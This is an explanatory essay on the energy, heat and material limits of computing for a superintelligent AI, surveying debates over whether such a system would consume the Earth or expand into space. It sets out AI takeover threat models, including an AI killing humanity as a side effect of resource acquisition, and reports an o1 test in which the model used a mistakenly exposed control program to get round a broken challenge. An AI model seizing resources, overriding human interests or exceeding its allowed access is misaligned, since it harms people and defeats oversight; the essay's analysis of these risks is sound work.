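# Energy, materials and space resources: the physical scale of computing for a highly capable AI

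## Energy, heat and computation: the quantities involved

Computers use electricity, take up space, give off heat, and contain refined silicon, copper and other materials. Researchers who think about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore asked how much computing the Earth could support, how fast anyone could build it, and whether machines in orbit, on the Moon or around the Sun could support more. They ask this chiefly about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might have a use for very large amounts of computing and might also be able to run the industry that supplies it.

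Opinions on the physical scale of a superintelligence's computing differ by many orders of magnitude. Some writers expect it to use up the Earth, some expect it to build mostly in space, and some expect growth to level off while the industry is still small compared with the planet. All of these writers make claims about how much power machines use, how much heat they shed and how fast their number grows.

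### Why a system might seek resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that energy, matter, space and time help with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well will tend to gather more of them unless something in its goals counts against doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in the paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In this literature, instrumental resource acquisition means seeking energy, matter or computing because they help with almost any goal. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to design medicines would probably both get further with ten times as many chips.

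The main objection is that a system has a strong reason to seek resources on a planetary scale only if its goals are open-ended, so that more is always better, and long-range, so that gains decades away count today. A system that has to finish one task by Friday gains nothing from a power station that takes years to build. Even an ordinary data centre takes two to three years to start operating, according to *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. Bostrom replies that a modest-looking goal may have no natural stopping point. For example, a system with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips could keep building instruments to become more certain that it had counted correctly. That reply assumes a system with no deadline and no penalty for using resources, and designers can try to add both. Whether training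 will produce open-ended goals is a question about AI systems that the physics does not settle.

Demand for computing does not depend on an AI having goals of its own. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the agency expected a further 75% rise in 2026. Five companies now invest more than the world does in producing oil and natural gas.

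### Power, energy and heat

Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate at which energy flows, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. Electricity statistics are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year, and statistics for all energy in exajoules (EJ) per year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and an exajoule is 10^18 joules. Dividing a year's energy by the length of the year gives the average power, so one TWh spread over the 8,760 hours of a year is 114 million watts. The larger units of power are the gigawatt (GW, a billion watts), the terawatt (TW, a trillion watts) and the petawatt (PW, a thousand trillion watts).

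Some energy sources are stocks and others are flows. A stock of fuel can run out, and more machines can drain it faster. Sunlight is a flow that won't run out on any timescale relevant here, but nobody can collect it faster than it arrives. The largest stock on Earth is probably deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel nuclear fusion. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates this stock at 15.8 trillion EJ, more than twenty million times the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium combined.

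Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A chip works by moving electric charge on and off billions of tiny switches, and each movement loses energy to electrical resistance. Almost none of the energy is stored in the result of the computation. A little leaves as light in optical fibres, which becomes heat when it is absorbed. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts must therefore get rid of 100 megawatts of waste heat. Better chips do more computation with each joule, within physical limits, but that energy still becomes heat. Cooling equipment moves the heat elsewhere, and the electricity that runs its pumps and fans adds to the total.

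The source of a data centre's electricity affects how much heat it adds to the planet. A solar panel on the ground mostly diverts energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, while burning gas or splitting uranium releases heat that sunlight would not have delivered. The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030 and coal to supply nearly half of it for AI data centres in China, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. For now, the added heat is too small for its direct warming to matter much globally.

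### What data centres use

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the equipment that keeps them running. Its servers contain general-purpose processors and, for AI, accelerators such as graphics processing units, which perform many simple calculations at once. The IEA estimates that servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, storage about 5%, and the switches and routers that link the servers to one another and to outside networks up to 5%. The share for cooling varies most, from about 7% at the efficient sites of the biggest cloud operators to over 30% at less efficient company-owned sites. Power comes from the grid, with batteries and rarely used generators as backup.

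AI hardware concentrates this power and heat in server racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single advanced rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and that AI racks will have to shed as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers produce. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. Their load can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth it.

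The IEA estimates that all data centres together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW and 17% more than in 2024. Use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. Average use is lower than the capacities announced for new sites because operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and add servers over time.

Total electricity use has so far grown even though energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' current use. But generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The main providers also reported three times as many active users as a year earlier.

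Even current electricity use by data centres is uncertain. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy sector, put it at 788 TWh for the same year, an average of 90 GW, in *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). That is 2.4% of world electricity generation, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, while the IEA's numbers imply about 1.7%. The reason for the gap is unclear. Statisticians in most countries do not measure data centres directly, and a gap this large is a reason to distrust very precise figures.

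The IEA's newest projection for data centre energy demand in 2030 is about 1,000 TWh, double the current level, as Kitson reports. The projection is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans (2026), in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article on the same outlook, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even those not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep their pledges. The projection has changed little in two years, from 945 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in the spring 2026 update and about 1,000 TWh now. In the spring update, the agency judged that shortages of chips, memory, grid connections and gas turbines had made faster near-term growth less likely.

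The range widens after 2030. The IEA's cases for 2035 run from about 700 TWh, if companies adopt AI slowly and supply chains stay tight, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption is strong and building is easy. The agency starts from the industry's forecasts of server shipments, so its cases describe ordinary commercial growth and are weak evidence about what a superintelligence directing its own factories could do.

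### From data centres to the Sun

Electricity for all purposes totalled 28,600 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Ember, an energy think tank, put the total at 31,779 TWh, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Data centres accounted for a small part of both the total and its recent growth. World demand rose by about 800 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and the agency's data-centre figures imply that data centres accounted for roughly 70 TWh of that increase.

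Primary energy is a wider measure that includes the fuel burned in engines, furnaces and power stations. It rose 1.7% in 2025 and passed 600 EJ, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 TW. Nachtrieb and Smith use 633 EJ, or 20 TW. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) explains that the Energy Institute counts all the energy in coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel, but only the electricity produced from renewables. About two thirds of primary energy is lost, mostly as heat, before it does useful work. An economy that ran on solar electricity could therefore do the same work with much less than 20 TW.

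Sunlight supplies far more power. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. The Earth, a disc 12,700 km across as seen from the Sun, intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of this, or 173,000 TW at the top of the atmosphere. It reflects around 30% of that back into space.

| Quantity | Average power | Conversion | Doublings from the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours | – | IEA |
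| Data centres, 2030 (projection) | 114 GW | 1,000 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours | 1.0 | Kitson; Euronews |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3.3 TW | 28,600 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours | 4.8 | IEA |
| World primary power | 20 TW | 633 EJ ÷ 31.6 million seconds | 2.6 | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 TW | 5.474 million EJ ÷ 31.6 million seconds | 13.1 | Nachtrieb and Smith |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 12 × 10^15 EJ ÷ 31.6 million seconds | 31.0 | Nachtrieb and Smith |

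The fourth column uses the arithmetic of exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same proportion in each period and so doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty by about a million. Sunlight at the Earth is 8,650 times world primary power. Thirteen doublings give 8,192, so the gap is slightly more than thirteen doublings. The power used by today's data centres would have to double between 21 and 22 times to equal all of that sunlight, and nearly 53 times to equal the Sun's entire output. The IEA and Energy Institute estimates of present data-centre use differ by 0.7 of a doubling.

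How long this growth would take depends mostly on the doubling time. With a continuous growth rate r, a quantity that starts at D(0) reaches D(0) × e^(rt) after t years, and its doubling time is 0.693 divided by r. Data-centre electricity use has lately grown by roughly 15% a year, which gives a doubling time of 4.6 years. If that rate continued, data centres would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 100 years, and as much as the Sun's total output in about 240. With a doubling time of one year, they would reach those levels in about 22 and 53 years. Half of any fixed supply is still unused one doubling time before it runs out, so a limit can seem distant until shortly before it is reached.

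Nachtrieb and Smith, who work at MIT's business school and at the rocket company Blue Origin, get shorter times. They assume that all the world's energy use grows by 15% a year, in which case it would equal the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 60 years. But world energy use rose by 1.7% in 2025, and data centres account for well under 1% of it. Even if data centres' energy use grew by 15% a year, it would take almost 40 years to reach the world's present 20 TW. The growth rate is also an input to their model, so its results are not evidence that such growth would last.

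By their estimate, the oceans' deuterium would last some 25 billion years at the present rate of world energy use, but only about 147 years if use grew by 15% a year. By then people would be releasing energy some 430,000 times as fast as the Earth receives it from the Sun. The planet could radiate that much only if its surface were hotter than the Sun's, so heat would end such growth on Earth long before the fuel ran out.

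Here, reshaping the planet means building enough industry to alter the Earth's surface, its climate or the sunlight it receives. Humanity already alters the surface and climate through farming and carbon dioxide emissions, while using only 20 TW. The amount of power machines would have to use to do so through scale alone depends on the source, since a terawatt from solar panels covers land while a terawatt from fusion adds heat. A useful marker is one percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or about 1,730 TW. That is some 87 times what the world uses now, or between six and seven doublings.

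## The view that a highly capable AI would use up the Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect a superintelligence to use far more than one percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and to make the planet uninhabitable in the process. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They expect this to happen without the AI hating anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs have no concern for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

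The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, Sable never launches a coordinated attack. It first makes people depend on it and build more computers for it, and later develops tiny molecular machines and fusion reactors. Fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people, though still cool enough for factories. The oceans boil away as coolant, which would take an enormous release of heat, and Sable finally turns all the Earth's matter into factories, solar panels and computers. A review in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, adds that in the book's account a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun, leaves the Earth in darkness.

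On this view, people would have no place in such a system's plans because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, and the blogger Scott Alexander retells the book's example in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep its users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. If its training goes slightly differently, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds the partners it wants.

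In this account, people can die from the heat of machines on the Earth or from the loss of sunlight to machines around the Sun. It is easy to calculate how much an AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight, but much harder to estimate how much it would give up by keeping the Earth cool.

### The Earth's share of sunlight

Many people doubt that a superintelligence would use the Earth's resources when space holds so many more. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), published by MIRI, responds to that doubt. It was aimed at effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of them argue that the size of the solar system will keep people safe.

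His answer starts from geometry. Picture a sphere around the Sun whose radius d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. The Earth's share of the light is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

The Earth's radius, R, is 6,371 km, and its distance from the Sun, d, is 149.6 million km, so R ÷ 2d is 2.13 × 10^-5. The square of that number is the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, about 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that collected all the Sun's light except the part bound for the Earth would forgo that fraction of the Sun's energy.

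Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any stranger who asked, but that does not give him a reason to do it, so a stranger would be unwise to count on the money.

Arnault does give money to charity, and Yudkowsky says the comparison is not meant to deny this. He uses it only to refute the inference that the Earth is safe because space is large, and it succeeds at that. Whether an AI would have some reason to spare the Earth is a separate question.

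The figure of 4.5 × 10^-10 is also a minimum, because the Sun appears as a disc, not a point. If the collectors formed a shell halfway between the Sun and the Earth, the shell would need a gap about 350,000 km in radius for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. About five millionths of the Sun's light would pass through this gap. Nearly all of that light would miss the Earth, so the AI would need more collectors farther out to catch it. The shell would also radiate its waste heat as infrared. If it did so evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power from the infrared as it now does from sunlight. With the gap open, the Earth would receive both and overheat, unless the AI aimed the waste heat elsewhere. With no gap, the Earth would go dark and its plants would die. Soares expects in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the Earth would also freeze, but the infrared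 could prevent that. Even a wasteful design would reduce the AI's energy supply by only a few millionths.

### Why trade might not protect people

Yudkowsky compares trading with the AI for sunlight to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault values the biscuit at more than $77, he will not pay that much if he can buy the same thing for less elsewhere.

Those who put their hopes in trade often appeal to comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century. The principle shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50.

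In the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs, and both sides gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. If they trade at two buns per hot dog, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

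The same reasoning applies to people and AI as long as computing is scarce. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who keeps the tasks that need a wide knowledge of the patient, because the computing needed for those tasks could diagnose thousands of scans instead. The principle shows who should do which task to produce the most, but not how the two sides divide the gains. A worker's wage can still be too low to live on, as *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. About a billion people in Africa, 78% of the population, cannot afford a healthy diet today, although they can trade.

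Ricardo's arithmetic also assumes that both parties survive and keep what they own. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer always covered the cost of their hay, and owners sent many to slaughter. Yudkowsky adds the example of the European conquest of the Americas. The colonists could have traded with the people who lived there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than the land.

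It would be hard for human labour to pass this test. The Earth receives 173,000 TW of sunlight, or about 22 megawatts for each of its eight billion people. If machines turned only a tenth of that into electricity, they would have about 2 megawatts for every person they displaced. The Earth would be worth more to an indifferent AI as a human home than as a power source only if the average person did more useful work than the AI's computers could do with 2 megawatts.

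Keeping people alive in sealed habitats would take much less energy than keeping the Earth, even counting the sunlight needed to grow their food. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the need of all humanity at 800 GW. That is about one part in 216,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. He counts only the energy that bodies use, and growing food in sunlight takes far more.

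### Why an AI might want all of it

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument needs at least one AI that goes on to take all the sunlight, and that the Earth would survive if every superintelligence stopped at a few gigawatts. He doubts that they would all stop, partly for a commercial reason. If an AI escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. If that developer gave up, a competitor would carry on.

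Yudkowsky argues that training is another reason, because an AI has to be persistent to solve hard problems. He cites a test of OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024. The testers told it to break into another computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug had stopped the target from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control program the testers had mistakenly left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky also points to the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but contests every pawn because it searches for winning moves.

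The o1 episode is good evidence that training can produce persistence within a task. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would want the Sun's energy, since the model needed nothing more once it had the text. Yudkowsky replies that a system with limited aims might still build a successor with unlimited ones, if that were the easiest way to get its work done. He also thinks training is likely to leave an AI with many goals, and that if even one were open-ended, more energy would always be useful.

 

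*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that the book barely argues for its premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. A system that was superhuman only at answering questions honestly would be a counterexample. Some AIs may also have wants that take little to satisfy, such as a wish for approval during training. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy these wants, but warns that this would stop working as a safeguard once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

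### Sunlight lost and time lost

The share of 4.5 × 10^-10 applies to an AI that already has the Sun's whole output. At the start, nearly every factory, mine and power station it can reach is on the Earth, along with the nearest ore. To keep the planet habitable, the AI would have to build fewer fusion plants, mine less and move into space with fewer machines. In the book's story, heat kills people at this early stage. Saving them would therefore delay the AI's expansion, and the $77 comparison does not include that delay.

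Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a comment on Soares's essay. He thought the by-products of rapid industrial growth were a much more important danger than a Dyson swarm, and guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. These are guesses, and the delay depends on how fast industry could grow on Earth and in space.

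A patient AI would lose very little by waiting. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a one-year delay would lose 2 × 10^-10 of its remaining energy. That is a little under half of what the AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight for those five billion years. Waiting also puts some distant galaxies out of reach forever, because the universe is expanding. Greenblatt estimates the total loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use.

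The calculation changes if the AI's goals favor earlier results. If they give each year's results 5% less weight than the previous year's, a month's delay reduces the total value the AI can achieve by about 0.4%. That is some nine million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth.

Competition can give even a patient AI a reason to hurry. If two rivals double their industry every year and one starts a month late, the late one stays about 6% smaller. If they double every month, it stays half the other's size and might lose a war. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because moving a few days faster can win one side a much larger share of the total.

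### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they do not believe in. He concluded that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI's decision than the extra resources.

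Soares replied that his essay was about an AI with no concern for people. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. He and Yudkowsky develop this answer in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they write that people who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and that an AI that liked people might likewise want to edit them. An AI that wanted to give people what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

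These examples give good reason to think that slight concern would not guarantee anyone a good life. They give less reason to think that it would usually end in extinction, since people survive in some form in several of them.

Greenblatt distinguishes keeping people alive from preserving the Earth. Preserving the Earth takes more of an AI's resources than keeping people alive in a shelter, and a shelter takes more than storing and running copies of their brains on computers. The copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared a little about people could therefore boil the oceans and keep the survivors in shelters.

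He also estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would fail through impatience, competition or neglect. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average. A reader who found the reasoning sound commented that the chance of even slight concern was no more than 10–15%. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from this estimate, which neither person based on measurement.

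#### Promises and payments from others

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if somebody offered it something in return. People could offer a deal while they still held power, and Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs would be most likely to accept. But nobody could make the AI keep its side of the deal afterwards.

Christiano suggested that a civilisation that kept control of its AIs could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat people well. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare people, which would take few of its resources. This works only if the AI takes the possibility seriously and nobody offers it a larger reward for doing something else. Soares doubts many arguments of this type, though he finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records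 to aliens. The AI would not need to keep the Earth to make that trade.

#### People as a source of information

Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange with Soares, objected that even an AI with no concern for people might value them for science. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter that asks a future AI to preserve humanity, argued similarly that people hold and produce information, which any AI needs. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI could keep records instead, and could build minds it found more interesting than human ones.

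A curious AI's reason to preserve the Earth depends largely on how complete its records of the planet could be. The Earth has the only known life, and scientists often discover late what they should have measured. This gives the AI a reason to study the planet thoroughly before dismantling it, but a weaker reason to leave it alone forever.

#### People as a threat

Soares gives another reason for an AI to kill people. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a serious rival. Shulman replied that an AI could post several superintelligent guards for every person, and that this would not take many resources compared with feeding that person. His reply applies to an AI that is already secure, but a weaker one might not be able to spare the guards. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because he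 thinks people would fight back rather than die passively as industry spread around them.

### What evidence could settle the dispute

Physicists can estimate how much sunlight and time an AI would lose by sparing the Earth. The share of sunlight is already known to several digits, and engineers could narrow the range for the delay by working out how quickly machines could multiply with and without the Earth's surface. But these estimates don't show whether an AI would accept the losses.

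Experiments on AI systems could help with that. Researchers could give systems chances to protect people by doing slightly worse at their assigned goals, without mentioning those people in the instructions, and see whether more capable models choose differently. They could check whether a system goes on gathering resources after it has finished its task, and how much it will give up to finish sooner. Tests with several AIs could show whether they can agree to limits that each would break if it expected the others to.

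Yudkowsky and Soares would give reassuring results little weight. They write that an AI can act kindly 95% of the time for reasons that lead to nothing good once it has many more options. Researchers cannot test what a present-day system would do if it were offered the Sun. Yudkowsky makes the same point about unambitious people. Nobody has offered them the universe, so their modest wishes are little evidence of what they would do with it. Researchers would learn more if they could find what inside a system produces its concern for people, and then check whether that concern persists when the system trains its own successor.

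## The view that computing belongs in space, at once or once the Earth is full

Yudkowsky argues that the resources in space would not stop an AI from using the Earth as well. Others think most of a superintelligence's computing would end up in space, but they disagree about when. Some expect it to leave early and to have little reason to fight people for the Earth. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, expects automated industry to grow on the Earth first and to move its computers into space once the planet cannot shed any more heat. By then machines would have covered much of the Earth, whereas they might change it very little if they left early.

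### Leaving early

In 1995 Charles Platt interviewed the roboticist Hans Moravec for Wired about a future in which robots move their work off the planet. Platt wrote, in an article quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, that robots need no air and are easy to shield from radiation, and that the asteroid belt has plenty of ore and no rules on pollution or safety. A small "seed colony" could use local ore and sunlight to build everything it needed, including copies of itself, and radio its research back to its owners. Moravec did not think distance would keep people safe. He worried that a company might go bankrupt and leave its robots in space unsupervised, where they would compete, evolve and turn all the local material into machines.

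Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has made similar forecasts. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he says AIs will realise that most resources are "not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space". In 2016 he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. Going from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings, so if the first factory started work in 2030, the number would have to double every six months.

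In online discussions of AI risk, some people find hope in the resources of space. They argue that space offers more sunlight, that rain, ice and mud make it harder for machines to copy themselves on Earth, and that Earth's gravity makes leaving the planet difficult. They add that eight billion people would resist losing their planet, while nobody lives in the asteroid belt, so a patient AI might prefer to build there for a thousand years rather than risk a war.

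Space has drawbacks for machines too. The middle of the asteroid belt is 2.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so sunlight there is about 7.3 times weaker. A square metre facing the Sun there gets about 190 watts, roughly the average for the Earth's surface counting nights and clouds. Panels near the Earth's orbit get seven times as much, but they are far from the asteroids' metal. Machines on Earth use air and water for cooling, but in a vacuum they can shed heat only by radiating it.

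### The cost of the next tonne

The main objection to this view is that people already know the asteroids hold more metal than all the Earth's mines, but they still mine in Australia because the next tonne costs less there. A superintelligence would find spaceflight much easier than people do, but it would also find mining on Earth easier.

Suppose a tonne of metal costs $100 to dig up in Australia and $1 million to fetch from an asteroid. An AI that did both jobs a hundred times more cheaply would pay $1 and $10,000, so it would still dig in Australia. Space becomes the better source only if the AI cuts costs there by a far larger factor than on Earth.

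If the metal is for a machine in orbit, however, the asteroid may be the cheaper source, because launching the Australian tonne at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $1.5 million. An AI might therefore use asteroids to build in space and mines to build on the Earth. Building on the Earth would become more expensive as the AI used up the best ores and sites, while building in space would become cheaper with practice. The AI would do best to expand in both places until the next unit of computing cost the same in each.

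Easily obtained resources in space could still protect some of the Earth, because an AI would have no reason to use the parts that were harder to exploit than space. People could enlarge that area by making the Earth harder to exploit or space easier to reach. But resources in space would have to become easy to obtain before industry on the ground had done serious damage.

Some people have suggested building a superintelligence into a spacecraft so that leaving Earth would be its easiest option. But sending a copy into space would not remove the copies in data centres. Similarly, *The Island Problem* argues that if there are many AIs, some might go to space while others stayed to use the nearest resources, which are the Earth's.

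### Separate territories

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that humans and superintelligent AI would settle into separate economies. The AIs would trade too fast for people to take part, and would want things that people do not value. They would move to orbital platforms, asteroids or the deep ocean. People would go back to living mostly from crafts, farming, art and care for one another, until it seemed as if superintelligence "never happened". The author thinks governments that forced an AI to stay and serve the human economy could cause the conflict they feared.

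The post uses joke names, such as "hyperwaffles", for the things AIs would want, because people could not understand the things themselves. Whatever they were, making them would take energy and matter, which people also need. Even machines in the deep ocean would heat the Earth. Commenters add that our own more refined wants have led to more farming and strip-mining. One suggests that an AI might block the Earth's sunlight for a year or ten to gain the computing power it needed to find better resources elsewhere.

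The author answers that the Earth contains only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass, so people need only make it slightly harder to take apart than the rest. The percentage is right, but nearly all the rest is hydrogen and helium in the Sun. The Earth holds about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system, and the asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass. An AI could leave the Earth alone if it used only a little metal, but not if it used most of the metal available.

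The author also names three conditions under which separation would fail. An AI might run short of resources before it had developed alternatives, it might need something found only in human territory, or its goals might require things that people value. The author thinks these are unlikely, but accepts that the transition would be extremely dangerous. An early shortage looks quite likely, however, because a new superintelligence would start with almost no industry in space. Even if separation would be stable once reached, people might not survive long enough to benefit from it.

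*The Limits to AIs* bases its version on ecology. Gause's law holds that two species cannot live off the same limited resource in the same place for long. Trees and grasses both need sunlight, but trees cannot grow above a certain height on a mountain, so grass can grow there without competing with them. The essay suggests that shortages of minerals such as copper and silver might create a similar "AI treeline". The comparison is not very comforting, because the grass gets only the land that trees cannot use, and engineers can find substitutes for scarce minerals, while trees cannot adapt to the cold.

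Other proposals rely on people to set the boundary while they are still in charge. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes that anyone who lets an AI improve itself should preserve the option to live without AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the solar system for people. Its author hopes that people who felt safe would think more clearly about what to do with everything else, and estimates that the reserve would take up one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10^24). These are reasonable requests of people who control their AIs, but they would not bind an AI that had escaped control.

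### Shulman's order of expansion

Shulman sets out his sequence in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. It begins with AI taking over skilled work, including the control of robots. Today, a company that builds more factories without hiring more workers gets less from each new factory. If robots can do the workers' jobs, factories, robots and power stations can increase together. This step assumes that AI can replace nearly everyone. If a few essential jobs still needed people, the number of people available to do them would limit growth.

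Industry then grows on the Earth, because the factories, ores and first workers are already there. Shulman thinks an advanced economy might double its energy supply in about a month. Some cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, double in as little as 12 hours. Wiblin objects that large, complex organisms multiply more slowly, and that human populations grow by perhaps 4% a year at best. Shulman replies that wild animals spend much of their energy finding food, and that every child has to learn from scratch, while a computer can copy a trained AI.

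That is a good answer about learning, but it does not show how quickly machines could build another chip factory. Bacteria show that physics allows fast self-replication, but the argument depends on the assumption that an industry made of steel, silicon and precision machinery could replicate almost as fast.

Some governments also have to let the machines spread. Shulman expects at least a few to do so, because a country that refused could soon be poor and defenceless beside one that agreed. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which gives France cheap electricity but could not enable it to supply the world or overpower its neighbours. He thinks the great powers might agree to slow down, for example to one doubling a year instead of one a month, so this step assumes that they would not agree to stop.

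In the next stage, industry fills the Earth. Shulman considers an economy that collects 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching the planet. That would supply about a million watts or more per person, which could run tens of thousands of AI workers for each. Five percent is 8,650 TW, about 430 times what the world uses now. Reaching that level would take nearly nine doublings, or nine months if industry doubled every month. Most sunlight falls on the oceans, where panels could float, and better mining could extract metal from poorer ores. Nuclear plants could supply still more energy, until the heat they added became the limit.

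Shulman's sequence therefore depends on somebody wanting the Earth to stay cool. An AI with no concern for people, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would stop adding heat only when it harmed the machines or when building elsewhere became cheaper. Shulman suggests that governments could treat heat like climate change and allocate quotas by population or past economic output. Under such quotas, industry would have to expand elsewhere while the Earth was still habitable.

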